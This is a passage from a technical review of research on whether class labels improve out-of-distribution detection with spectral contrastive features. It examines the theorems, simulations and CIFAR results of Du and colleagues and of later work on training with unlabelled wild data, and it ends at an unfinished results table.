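Adding images of 80 known classes without labels lowered accuracy, while adding them with labels raised it by 13.2 points. These accuracies are for images that the network saw without labels during training, whereas an OOD detector has to recognise classes that were absent from training.

### Training on label edges alone

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Mean Regularized Spectral Contrastive Learning*, study a fully supervised spectral loss, in which every pair of images from one class is a positive pair and copies of the same image get no special treatment. They also add a constant $s$ to the dot product of each negative pair before squaring it. At the minimum, every copy of every image in class $c$ has the same feature, $h_c$. With $r$ classes of equal size and at least $r$ dimensions, these class vectors satisfy

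$$h_c \cdot h_c = r - s, \qquad h_c \cdot h_{c'} = -s \quad (c \neq c').$$

With $s = 0$, the class vectors are at right angles. With $s = 1$, they are as far apart as possible, which is about 96 degrees for ten classes. Ordinary classifiers approach a similar arrangement late in training, which is called neural collapse. Each feature equals its class mean exactly only if no altered copy could have come from two different classes. This condition rules out the few edges between Ragdolls and Sphynxes in the cat example.

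Zhou and colleagues test this loss on classification, including with wrong labels, but not on OOD detection. With $s = 0$, all $r$ retained eigenvalues equal 1, so under the out-of-sample formula an unfamiliar input's feature is a weighted average of the class vectors. A Scottish Fold tied equally to Ragdolls and Sphynxes would lie halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each, and a k-NN score could flag it. One tied only to Ragdolls would have the same feature as a Ragdoll. A trained network may still separate the second cat from Ragdolls, since it doesn't compute its features from the formula, but the loss doesn't train it to do so.

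### What the detection theorem bounds

Du and colleagues compare linear probes that separate ID from OOD inputs, using features trained with and without labels. The lowest error a probe can reach is hard to analyse, so they replace it with an upper bound based on least squares. Let $Z$ contain the features of $N$ ID and $M$ OOD inputs, and let $Y$ have one column that marks the ID inputs with a 1 and another that marks the OOD inputs. The bound is

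$$B = \frac{2}{N+M} \min_\theta \left\|Y - Z\theta\right\|_F^2,$$

and the theorems concern the difference $G = B_{\text{unlabelled}} - B_{\text{labelled}}$. A positive $G$ means that labels lower the upper bound on the error. It doesn't follow that they lower the error.

$B$ can fall even when the lowest possible probe error rises. In a small example, 50 ID and 50 OOD inputs each have two features, a constant and one other coordinate. Without labels, that coordinate is 0 for every ID input, 1 for 45 OOD inputs and 20 for the other five. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 classifies every input correctly, but the five extreme values distort the least-squares fit, so $B$ is 0.89. If labels move those five inputs from 20 to 0, where they are indistinguishable from ID inputs, $B$ falls to 0.18, which gives a $G$ of 0.71, but the lowest possible error rises from 0 to 5%.

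### The two theorems

To prove Theorem 1, Du and colleagues treat the labels as a small change to the unlabelled graph and ask how $B$ responds. They also let labels change the similarities between OOD and ID inputs. If $o_c(x)$ is the probability that altering a photograph of class $c$ gives the OOD input $x$, the labels add $\phi_l \sum_c o_c(x)\, q_c(x')$ to its similarity with the ID input $x'$. Standard formulas for the derivatives of eigenvalues and eigenvectors then lead to

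$$G \geq \frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\,\epsilon,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant and

$$\epsilon = 2\sum_c o_c^\top \bar{A}_{\mathrm{OI}}\, q_c + (1 - ab)\sum_c \|q_c\|^2 + 2\ell^2\left(ab\,\frac{g-k}{g-1} - 1\right)\sum_c \|q_c\|_1.$$

In this formula, $a = \|\bar{A}_{\mathrm{OI}}\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared similarities between OOD and ID inputs, and $b = \|\bar{A}\|_F^2$ is the corresponding sum among ID inputs, both computed without labels. The longest ID feature has length $\ell$, and the $k$-th eigenvalue is at least $g$ times as large as the next one. The term with $o_c$ is large when the labels strengthen similarities that already exist. The term with $1 - ab$ is unfavorable to labels whenever $ab$ exceeds 1, but the last term can offset it if $g$ is large enough.

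Theorem 2 simplifies this by assuming that $g > k$ and that there are many inputs:

$$\epsilon \geq \left[1 + a\,(2N^2 - b)\right] \sum_c \|q_c\|^2.$$

Du and colleagues conclude that labels help most when OOD inputs are close to ID inputs (large $a$), when the unlabelled ID graph is sparsely connected (small $b$), and when ID inputs are strongly linked to labelled inputs across the classes (large $\sum_c \|q_c\|^2$).

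The conclusion about near OOD inputs follows from the formula, since the bound grows almost in proportion to $a$. It also makes intuitive sense, because far OOD inputs may already be separate without labels, which leaves nothing to improve.

For a normalised adjacency matrix, $b$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. A small $b$ indicates weak clusters rather than few edges. Four vertices connected only to themselves, the sparsest possible case, have $b = 4$, while four vertices connected equally to one another have $b = 1$. In the cat example, $b$ is 1.82. The value of $b$ hardly affects the bound, because it lies between 1 and $N$ while the term next to it is $2N^2$. With 120 inputs, the full range of $b$ changes the bracket by only about 0.4%.

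The condition on $q_c$ is also hard to interpret as strong links across classes. In the cat example, $\sum_c \|q_c\|^2$ is 0.9. If altering a photograph of either breed produced each of the four copies with equal probability, the links between breeds would be stronger, but the sum would fall to 0.5. If $q_c$ contains actual probabilities, the sum is largest when each class's copies are concentrated on a few vertices.

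The simplified bound is always positive, so it implies that labels lower $B$ for every kind of OOD input. But the grey cube shows that labels can promote the wrong eigenvector and raise the squared error in a closely related setting.

### A simulation with 120 points

Du and colleagues illustrate the theorems with three ID classes of 40 points each. Augmentation connects two points with a strength of about 0.8, 0.75 or 0.7 within the three classes and 0.1 between classes, plus a little random noise. The features have two dimensions, and the weights are $\phi_u = 1$ and $\phi_l = 0.5$. For near OOD inputs, whose similarity matrix has a norm $\|\bar{A}_{\mathrm{OI}}\|_F$ of 60, labels reduced the probe's error from 0.09 to 0. For far OOD inputs, with a norm of 24, the error was 0 with and without labels.

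This is direct evidence that labels can help with near OOD inputs, at least in a simple graph. The far OOD error is already zero, so that result doesn't show whether labels would help when far OOD inputs are hard to detect.

In further runs with near OOD inputs, Du and colleagues weakened the connections within each class by 0.1, which reduced the norm of the ID matrix from 1.20 to 1.16. Labels then lowered the error by 0.14, from 0.16 to 0.02, compared with 0.09 before. The larger improvement is in the direction expected from the condition on $b$, but Theorem 2 can't account for its size, because the drop in $b$ from 1.44 to 1.35 changes the bracket in the theorem by only about 0.0003%.

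They then strengthened the connections again, both within and between classes, to test the effect of $q_c$. Labels now reduced the error from 0.16 to 0. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $q_c$ either, because the stronger connections between classes also lowered $b$ to about 1.10.

A separate table compares $G$ with the lower bound as the OOD inputs become more similar to the ID data:

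| Norm of the OOD–ID matrix | Reported bound | $G$ | Bound as a share of $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 78% |
| 72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 75% |
| 84 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 76% |
| 96 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 95% |
| 108 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 120 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 92% |

$G$ and the bound both rise almost steadily, and the bound never exceeds $G$. It is unclear what $G$ measures. At a norm of 60, its value matches the drop in the probe's error from 0.09 to 0. At a norm of 120, it is too large to be a drop in the lowest error, which can't exceed 0.5 because a probe that is wrong more than half the time can swap its two answers.

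The reported bounds also don't match the formula in Theorem 2. At a norm of 60, $a$ is 3,600. With 120 ID points, $2N^2 - b$ is about 28,799, and the connection strengths give a $\sum_c \|q_c\|^2$ of about 70. The product of these three values is more than 7 billion. With the constant $C$ given in the proof and $\phi_l = 0.5$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is at least one third, so the theorem would put $G$ above 2 billion, although $G$ cannot exceed 2 by definition. Part of the problem is that the simulated connection strengths are not probabilities, since those of a single point add up to about 40 instead of 1. The proof also contains errors that affect the size of the bound.

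### Problems in the proof

The proof replaces $G$ with its slope at $\phi_l = 0$, multiplied by $\phi_l$. This is a reasonable approximation for very weak labels, but the simulation and the image experiments use positive weights that may not be small enough. In the cat example with $\phi_u = 1$, the eigenvalue for differences within a breed is $0.3/(1 + 2\phi_l)$. Its slope at zero is −0.6, so the linear approximation reaches 0 at $\phi_l = 0.5$, where the actual eigenvalue is 0.15. The slope at zero also can't account for the red cylinder example, where a strong enough link changed the order of two eigenvectors.

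The proof also assumes that each vector $q_c$ is a combination of the retained eigenvectors and stays unchanged when each component is divided by its eigenvalue. This is possible only if every eigenvector that contributes to $q_c$ has eigenvalue 1. The proof takes all vertices to have equal degrees, and in a connected graph of this kind, the only eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 has the same entry for every input. Altering a photograph of any class would then produce every copy with equal probability, and the label edges would carry no information about class. The assumption about $q_c$ is therefore compatible with informative labels only if the unlabelled graph is already disconnected.

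The cat graph is connected and violates this assumption, because $q_c$ has a component along the breed eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is 0.8. The simulation violates it too. Ignoring the noise, its leading eigenvalues are 1, about 0.48 and about 0.45. These values also conflict with the requirement that $g > k$. Du and colleagues' features keep two dimensions, so the second eigenvalue would have to be more than twice the third, but it is only about 1.08 times as large. They report a largest gap of 872 and conclude that the requirement holds, but that gap comes after the third eigenvalue.

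The proof requires $q_c$ to be a combination of retained eigenvectors. This also excludes the main way labels helped with the coloured objects, where the labelled cylinder added information that the features had previously discarded.

The published version of Lemma 6 contains an algebraic error. The proof needs the largest eigenvalue of $\bar{A}^{-2}$, which is $1/\gamma_{\min}^2$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\bar{A}$. The paper uses $\gamma_{\min}^2$ instead. In the cat example, where $\gamma_{\min} = 0.3$, the correct value is 11.1 and the paper's is 0.09. The next step replaces $\gamma_{\min}^2$ with $b$, which is larger but still only 1.82 in this example. The proof subtracts a term multiplied by this quantity, so a value that is too small can make the lower bound too high.

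Lemma 3 has a similar error. It replaces the smallest eigenvalue of $(Z^\top Z)^{-1}$ with the largest eigenvalue of $Z^\top Z$, when it should use the reciprocal of that eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue were 10, for example, the lemma would use 10 instead of 0.1. The mistake carries over into $C$, which multiplies the whole bound.

The proof of Theorem 2 also simplifies the graph by assuming that every ID photograph has the same probability of producing every ID copy. The resulting graph has no class structure, whereas connections within a class in the simulation are seven or eight times as strong as those between classes.

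The published theorems do not establish that labels help more with near OOD inputs, so the evidence for this comes from the simulation and from tests on real images. A corrected proof might still show it, but the result could depend on the graph in a different way.

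## CIFAR tests with and without class labels

Du and colleagues also compared training with and without labels on real photographs. The edge weights are unknown for these images, so the comparison relies on how well the detectors perform. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using the five-term loss with or without its label terms, and averaged the results over three runs. They conclude that labels help most with near OOD inputs. The results support this when the detector is a linear probe, but much less clearly when it uses a k-NN score, as a deployed system might.

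### Three ways to test the same features

The near OOD dataset is whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the network was not trained on. Five datasets serve as far OOD: house numbers (SVHN), textures, photographs of places (Places365), and a cropped and a resized version of LSUN, a collection of scenes.

Du and colleagues test the features in three ways. They train a matched probe on 75% of an OOD dataset and test it on the remaining 25%. They train a transfer probe on 300,000 random images and test it on OOD datasets not used in its training. The k-NN score uses no OOD examples.

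The matched probe comes closest to the theory, and the k-NN score comes closest to practice. This table shows how many percentage points labels added to AUROC:

| ID data | Test | Near OOD | Far OOD, mean | Far OOD, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Matched probe | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transfer probe | 12.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 to 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | k-NN | 15.7 | 12.4 | −7.5 to 28.0 |
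| CIFAR-10 | Matched probe | 3.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transfer probe | 5.8 | 1.7 | −0.5 to 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | k-NN | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 to 14.6 |

The near OOD gain is larger than the mean far OOD gain in all six rows, but in three of them at least one far OOD dataset has a larger gain than the near OOD dataset.

Results on the two ID datasets are not directly comparable, because label edges carry about twice the share of the total weight for CIFAR-10 as for CIFAR-100, and the features come from different layers. Du and colleagues report only one pair of weights for each dataset, so their results don't show how the benefit depends on the strength of the label edges.

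### Results with a linear probe

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels raised the matched probe's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.93% to 89.01%. As in the simulation, labels could improve far OOD detection very little, because AUROC without them was already 99.96% on house numbers and at least 99.20% on the other far datasets.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, labels slightly lowered the matched probe's AUROC on three of the five far datasets. The largest drop was on Places365, from 99.91% to 99.68%. On CIFAR-100, the near dataset, AUROC rose from 89.29% to 92.83%.

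The paper's main comparison comes from the transfer probe, which leaves more room for improvement. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels raised AUROC on near OOD from 55.42% to 67.72%, a gain of 12.3 points, which Du and colleagues compare with a gain of 6.06 points on far OOD. The second figure is for cropped LSUN, the far dataset that gained most, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the difference between near and far OOD.

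Part of the difference comes from the starting AUROC. Without labels, the near-OOD AUROC was 55.42%, and adding labels closed 28% of the 44.58-point gap to a perfect score. On the far datasets, labels closed 14% of the gap for textures, 37% for cropped LSUN, and about a quarter for the other three. By this measure, labels helped about as much with near OOD inputs as with most far ones.

The near OOD detector also remained poor. Its FPR95 was 94.54% without labels, almost the 95% that random guessing would give. Labels reduced it only to 91.07%, so the detector still accepted about nine out of ten unfamiliar images.

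With CIFAR-10 as ID data, labels helped the transfer probe more on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. AUROC rose by 6.7 points on house numbers, from 91.71% to 98.43%, and by 5.8 on CIFAR-100, from 86.65% to 92.42%. The difference was larger in FPR95, which fell by 28 points on house numbers, from 36.60% to 8.62%, and by 15 on CIFAR-100. On textures, labels made both measures slightly worse.

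### Results with the k-NN score

The k-NN results for CIFAR-100 look quite different. The table lists AUROC in per cent, starting with the dataset that was hardest to detect without labels:

| OOD dataset | Without labels | With labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 57.91 | 85.89 | +27.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 58.57 | 74.31 | +15.74 |
| Textures | 61.68 | 81.11 | +19.43 |
| Places365 | 70.68 | 85.28 | +14.60 |
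| LSUN, cropped | 75.50 | 83.23 | +7.73 |
| House numbers | 93.85 | 86.31 | −7.54 |

Without class labels, AUROC was almost the same for resized LSUN, a far dataset, and CIFAR-10, the near dataset. Adding labels helped much more on resized LSUN than on CIFAR-10, and it also helped more on Textures than on CIFAR-10.

The detector's score without labels predicts the gain from adding them better than whether the dataset is near or far. The gains shrink steadily down the table, except that CIFAR-10 gained less than its position suggests. Random error can create some of this pattern, because a score without labels that is low by chance inflates the gain. But the scores without labels span 36 points, and their standard deviations across runs are at most about 5, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

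With CIFAR-10 as ID data, textures was the hardest dataset without labels and gained the most from them, with AUROC rising from 78.29% to 92.89%. AUROC rose by 9.7 points on house numbers and by 9.0 on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset. Cropped LSUN was the easiest without labels. Its AUROC rose by only 1.8 points with them, and its FPR95 worsened from 26.08% to 36.32%.

The mean near and far gains differ by 3.3 points for CIFAR-100 and 1.2 for CIFAR-10. If the errors are independent, the reported standard deviations across runs imply standard errors of about 3.0 and 1.1 points for these differences, so neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. The CIFAR-100 difference also depends on the house-number images. Without them, the mean far gain would be 17.4 points, more than the near gain of 15.7.

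The FPR95 results support the near OOD claim more strongly. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels reduced FPR95 by 8.0 points for near OOD and by an average of 4.6 points for far OOD. With CIFAR-10, the reductions were 18.5 and 9.6 points. The far OOD results again varied widely between datasets. With CIFAR-100, labels reduced FPR95 more on three of the five far datasets than on the near one, but raised it from 27.27% to 55.39% on house numbers.

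In the k-NN results, near OOD inputs remain the hardest to detect even after labels improve detection, but this doesn't establish that labels matter most for those inputs. With labels, the AUROC in the CIFAR-100 tests was between 81% and 86% for every far dataset and 74.31% for the near one. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it was above 92% for every far dataset and 90.94% for the near one.

### Why labels can hurt on house numbers

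When the network was trained with labels, the matched probe still separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.97%. The network therefore did not simply discard the information that distinguishes them. Some direction in feature space still separates the two, but the distance to nearby training features reflects the difference less well than it does without labels.

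Labels can change distances in this way because they pull different images of one class together and rearrange the classes relative to one another. This can move an unfamiliar image closer to a class, even if a linear classifier can still detect it. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. Strong label edges aren't enough to cause the problem, since they carry a larger share of the weight on CIFAR-10, where labels improved k-NN detection of house numbers.

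Labels often made distances more useful. In the CIFAR-100 tests, the transfer probe had a higher AUROC than k-NN on four of the six OOD datasets without labels, but k-NN was better on five of the six with labels. This is probably because label edges reduce variation within a class, which affects a distance score more than a probe. In the CIFAR-10 tests, however, the transfer probe was better on all six datasets with or without labels.

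### Probe errors that are not error rates

Du and colleagues also use the image experiments to check the theory, by measuring the "linear probing error", which the paper defines as the share of inputs that the best linear classifier gets wrong. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and no labels, the reported value for the transfer probe on textures is 1.05, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

That is the only average above 1, but others are also too high to be error rates. On near OOD, the transfer probe without labels has a reported error of 0.97 and an AUROC of 55.42%. Whenever a detector rejects an ID image and accepts an OOD image, it has scored that pair in the wrong order. An AUROC of 55.42% means that at most 44.58% of pairs are in the wrong order. If the test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the error rate therefore can't be higher than about 72%. Equal numbers are a natural assumption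 because the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets each contain 10,000 images.

The reported values are more likely to be averages of a loss function, which can exceed 1 when the probe is confidently wrong. One figure caption calls the quantity a "linear probing loss". The least-squares bound $B$ from the theorems can also exceed 1, up to 2. A lower loss is still evidence of a better probe, but the values don't measure the quantity as defined.

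This affects the checks because they appear to take $G$, the benefit of labels, from the same values. For near OOD with CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels lowered the matched probe's reported error from 0.27 to 0.19, a drop equal to the reported $G$ of 0.08. For CIFAR-10, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.10, again matching the reported $G$ of 0.14. The theorems define $G$ as a difference between two values of $B$, so these checks may be measuring something else.

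The CIFAR-100 value is also uncertain, because the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.07 for the drop of 0.08. The evidence is stronger for CIFAR-10, where the standard error is about 0.04 for a drop of 0.14.

### Matrix norms that are too large

According to Theorem 2, labels should help more when the unlabelled ID graph has a smaller matrix norm. To test this, Du and colleagues computed the norm and $G$ after different amounts of training, with the other CIFAR dataset as near OOD:

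| Epochs | Norm, CIFAR-100 | $G$, CIFAR-100 | Norm, CIFAR-10 | $G$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20,191 | 0.01 | 19,873 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 19,549 | 0.03 | 19,762 | 0.04 |
| 120 | 18,939 | 0.06 | 17,539 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 16,073 | 0.06 | 16,640 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 15,509 | 0.08 | 15,982 | 0.14 |
| 240 | 14,810 | 0.09 | 15,361 | 0.15 |

The norm falls as $G$ rises, as predicted, but the reported values can't be norms of the normalised adjacency matrix of the training images. The eigenvalues of that matrix lie between 0 and 1, and its squared norm is the sum of their squares, so the norm for $N$ points is at most $\sqrt{N}$. Each CIFAR training set has 50,000 images, so the maximum is about 224. The full augmentation graph is much larger because it also contains every altered copy, but a norm of 20,191 would require at least 408 million vertices, and the full matrix for a graph of that size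 would be too large to store.

A more basic problem is that the norm changes during training. The edge weights in the theory depend only on the photographs and how the augmentations alter them. Training changes neither, so the norm should be the same at every epoch.

Du and colleagues don't explain how they computed the norms, but the values would fit a table of similarities between the network's features for every pair of the 50,000 training images. A norm of 20,191 would then correspond to a typical similarity of about 0.40, and 14,810 to about 0.30. The spectral loss pushes the dot products of unrelated images towards zero, so such a norm would tend to fall as training continues.

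The table may therefore show only that labels help more after longer training. The individual steps don't suggest a close link with the norm either. For CIFAR-100, the largest drop in the norm came between epochs 120 and 160, when $G$ didn't change. The norm fell much less between epochs 80 and 120, but $G$ doubled.

Even taken at face value, the norms poorly explain the change in $G$. With $N = 50{,}000$, the reported drop for CIFAR-100 would raise the relevant factor in Theorem 2 by about 4%, while $G$ increased ninefold. A better test would keep training length fixed and vary the augmentations, which do change the graph.

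### Similarity between OOD and ID images

Another check concerns the similarity between OOD and ID images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the OOD–ID matrix has a norm of 2,334 for house numbers, with $G$ at 0.00, and 2,739 for CIFAR-10, with $G$ at 0.08. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the norm is 2,583 for house numbers, with $G$ at 0.00, and 2,876 for CIFAR-100, with $G$ at 0.14.

The direction agrees with the theory, but each comparison has only two OOD datasets. House numbers were already almost perfectly separable for the matched probe, so $G$ had to be close to zero whatever the norm was. Norms for the other four far datasets would have tested the theory better. A matrix norm also grows with the number of images, and Du and colleagues don't say how many they used, so part of the difference may come from the size of the datasets.

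### The eigenvalue gap

Theorem 2 also requires the $k$-th eigenvalue to be more than $k$ times as large as the next one. Du and colleagues report largest ratios of about 7,741 for CIFAR-10 and 8,835 for CIFAR-100. Because both ratios are well above 512, the number of dimensions in their features, they conclude that the assumption holds for a suitable $k$.

As in the simulation, however, the gap has to occur at the number of dimensions the features have, and Du and colleagues don't report where it occurs for the images.

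The ratios are also hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 test by Saunshi and colleagues, which suggested that the leading eigenvalues of a real augmentation graph are all about 0.99 or higher, so the ratio between neighbouring ones would be close to 1. A huge ratio could easily arise if the matrix came from the network's features instead. The matrix of dot products between 512-dimensional features has at most 512 nonzero eigenvalues, so the next one would be zero apart from rounding error. The large gap would then reflect only the number of feature dimensions.

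### Later results on near OOD

No other group appears to have replicated the comparison. More recent work examines whether large pretrained models make labels unnecessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that near OOD detection has been difficult with a frozen model's features and that supervised fine-tuning can improve it substantially. It studies two very different detectors that use neither ID labels nor fine-tuning, and concludes that scaling up the pretrained model makes detection without labels possible.

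This doesn't contradict the finding that labels help a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100, because large pretrained models learn from far more data. Even pretrained models may still need labels in some cases. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) reports that existing methods without labels fail on a task designed to expose training objectives that carry no information about the ID classes. However, Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Position* that a classifier trained only on ID classes can't be expected to identify OOD inputs. The CIFAR tests don't support a claim that strong, since near OOD AUROC with labels was above chance in every test, though only 67.72% with the CIFAR-100 transfer probe.

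## Training on unlabelled data that contains unfamiliar inputs

Du and colleagues trained their networks only on ID images, so the features of OOD inputs depended on how each network generalised. In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li (2024) add unlabelled images, some showing new classes, to the training set. The new-class images become vertices of the augmentation graph, so the eigenvectors give them features without an out-of-sample formula. However, the developer needs unlabelled images that already include the kinds of input the detector should reject.

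### What wild data contains

A classifier in use collects such images as a by-product. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, call them wild data and describe them as a mixture of three distributions:

$$P_{\mathrm{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\, P_{\mathrm{in}} + \pi_c\, P_{\mathrm{covariate}} + \pi_s\, P_{\mathrm{semantic}}.$$

For a network trained on photographs of cars in sunshine, wild data might include more cars in sunshine, cars in snow, and deer. The system should recognise the cars in both kinds of weather and reject the deer, but none of the wild images is labelled. In the main experiments $\pi_c$ is 0.5 and $\pi_s$ is 0.1, so half the wild images show known classes under changed conditions, a tenth show new classes, and the remaining 40% are ordinary ID images.

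Older methods expect a training set that contains only outliers. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on known outliers, and a variant from Liu and colleagues trains it to give them high energy. If a developer uses wild data as the outlier set, both methods also treat the snowy cars as outliers.

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduces WOODS, a method for unlabelled mixtures of ID and new-class images. WOODS trains the detector to accept as few of the unlabelled images as possible, while rejecting only a small share of the labelled ID images, typically 5%, and keeping the classification loss below a limit. Unlabelled ID images look like labelled ones, so a detector that accepts the labelled ones has to accept them too. It can improve only by rejecting the other images in the mixture, which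 all belong to new classes.

When the unlabelled mixture includes covariate-shifted images, training pushes WOODS to reject those as well. Bai and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, house numbers as the new classes, and CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, taken from the CIFAR-10-C dataset, as the shifted data. The detector flagged 58.5% of a validation mixture in which 60% of the images were either noisy or from the new classes. The network classified only 52.8% of the noisy images correctly, against 75.1% for an ordinary classifier trained without unlabelled data.

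Their own method, SCONE, changes one constraint. Labelled ID images must have an energy below a negative margin, such as −10, while the detector still rejects only images with an energy above 0. Low energy requires large logits, and if the network's outputs change smoothly, images close to an ID image get large logits too. In a two-class case, suppose that every shifted image lies within a distance $\delta$ of an ID image of its class in a fixed feature space, and that the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the labelled ID images all satisfy the constraints, a margin below

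$$-\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L\delta$$

guarantees that the system accepts every shifted image and classifies it correctly. With $L\delta = 4$, any margin below about −2.7 is enough.

Moving the margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images from 52.8% to 84.7%, but it also raised FPR95 on house numbers from 2.1% to 10.9%. The trade-off depends on the type of damage. With defocus blur instead of noise, WOODS already classified 94.8% of the blurred images correctly. The margin increased that accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and raised FPR95 from 0.9% to 11.2%.

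### From the graph to a detector

Wang and Li use the same mixture but replace the constraints with the spectral loss. The graph has the same two kinds of edge as the labelled graph for ID data, and the loss has the same five terms, but both also cover the wild images. As in novel class discovery, the loss therefore pushes known classes away from new ones. It also pushes images of known classes away from unlabelled images of the same class, and the terms for positive pairs have to counteract this.

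In the CIFAR-10 tests, Wang and Li keep the labels of half the training images and put the other half into the wild mixture. They train a Wide ResNet from scratch with the spectral loss for 1,000 epochs, then fine-tune it with cross-entropy on the labelled images for 20 epochs. The detector applies a k-NN score with $K = 50$ to the fine-tuned features. Fine-tuning moves the network away from the minimum of the spectral loss, so the eigenvector description applies only to the first stage.

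The loss in the paper's main text also swaps the weights $\phi_l$ and $\phi_u$, which affects the reported settings. The appendix correctly attaches $\phi_l$, the weight of the label edges, to the terms that involve labels, and $\phi_u$ to the terms for copies of one image. The comparisons below assume that the experiments followed the appendix.

### Two angels, two tigers and a panda

Wang and Li illustrate the theory with five images. The labelled ID data are sketches of an angel and a tiger. The covariate-shifted images are paintings of an angel and a tiger, and the new class is a panda.

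Altering an image usually gives a copy of the same kind. Relative to that probability, the alteration changes the style but keeps the class with probability $a$, and changes the class but keeps the style with probability $b$. Both are small, and the example treats the probability of changing class and style together as practically zero. The features have three dimensions, so they keep three of the five eigenvectors. The table gives the eigenvalues to first order in $a$ and $b$, with numbers for $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.053$:

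| What the eigenvector separates | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing among the angels and tigers | 1 | 1 |
| The panda from everything else | 1 | 1 |
| Angels from tigers | $1 - 4b$ = 0.788 | $1 - 4b$ = 0.788 |
| Sketches from paintings | $1 - 4a$ = 0.800 | $1 - 4.5a$ = 0.775 |
| Sketched angel and painted tiger from the other two | $1 - 4a - 4b$ = 0.588 | $1 - 4.5a - 4b$ = 0.563 |

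The first two eigenvectors always fill two of the dimensions. Without labels, the third dimension encodes style, so the sketched angel and the sketched tiger have the same feature, and no linear probe trained on the sketches can tell them apart. With labels, the third dimension encodes class, and a probe trained on the sketches also classifies both paintings correctly. This switch also occurs with the exact eigenvalues instead of the first-order approximation. If alteration never changes class and style together, the exact eigenvalues are 0.817 for class and 0.827 for style without labels, and 0.817 for class and 0.809 for style with them.

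At these settings, labels help only if $b$ lies between $a$ and $1.125a$. Below that range the features record class even without labels, and above it they record style even with labels. Wang and Li give the probe's error in the bad case as 2, although they define it as a misclassification rate. If the probe can't separate the features, it gives both paintings the same label and gets one wrong, so the rate is 50%.

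The example also doesn't show labels linking different images of one class, as they normally do. Each class has only one labelled image, so its label edges join copies of that image, which already had edges. With Wang and Li's weights, $\phi_u = 5$ and $\phi_l = 1$, adding labels is exactly the same as drawing each sketch twice as often. Sketches then make up two-thirds of the draws from the four known-class images instead of half. The factor in front of $a$ is one divided by the product of the sketch and painting shares, so it rises from $1/(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 4$ to $1/(\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}) = 4.5$. Drawing the paintings twice as often, with no labels, would also raise it to 4.5.

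### What the distance to the panda measures

Wang and Li judge detection by the mean squared distance between ID features and new-class features. They prove that labels always increase this distance in this example. For the values in the table, it rises from about 7.9 to 10.3.

The result follows mostly from the approximation, though, which removes every edge between the panda and the other images. This gives the panda its own eigenvector with the highest possible eigenvalue, so the features separate it perfectly with or without labels. The panda is an extreme case of far OOD. The theorem doesn't cover the much harder case of a Scottish Fold with edges to both Ragdolls and Sphynxes.

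The increase in distance is also mostly a change of scale. Ideal spectral features are longer for rarer inputs, and the extra label edges reduce the panda's share of the total edge weight from 17% to 12%. The squared length of its feature therefore grows from 5.8 to 8.2, while that of the ID features hardly changes. With or without labels, the panda's feature is at a right angle to every ID feature, so its distance from them is about 1.41 once the k-NN score has scaled the features to length 1.

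Even a real increase in the mean distance wouldn't guarantee a lower detection error. Suppose that all ID images have the same feature vector. If 90% of the OOD panda images lie at a squared distance of 20 from it and the other 10% have that same vector, the mean squared distance is 18, but every distance score misses the 10%. If every panda image lay at a squared distance of 2, a detector could catch them all, even though the mean would be only 2.

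An appendix covers a more realistic case, in which the panda is a painting too and has edges to the painted angel and tiger. The panda then no longer takes up a separate dimension with eigenvalue 1. One eigenvector captures both style and the difference between the panda and the rest, which leaves the third dimension for class whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive. Unfamiliar images in the new style can therefore help the network classify familiar objects in that style. They can increase or decrease the panda's mean distance, depending on $a$ and $b$.

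Wang and Li tested the prediction about accuracy by treating half of the CIFAR-10 classes as known. Accuracy on noisy images of the known classes was 88.2% when the new-class images in the wild data were noisy images from the other half, and 80.1% to 86.8% when they came from one of five other datasets. This agrees with the theory, but the new-class CIFAR-10 images also resemble the known classes more in content, so the shared noise may not be the reason for the higher accuracy. The paper reports only accuracy for this test, though it would also have been a good test of near OOD detection.

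### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses a separate network for each of five far OOD datasets. Wang and Li used Bai and colleagues' results for the rival methods that train on wild data. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, followed by mean classification accuracy over the five runs. "Energy" is the version of outlier exposure that trains on energy, and the k-NN column is for an ordinary classifier trained without wild data.

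| | k-NN | Energy | WOODS | SCONE | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
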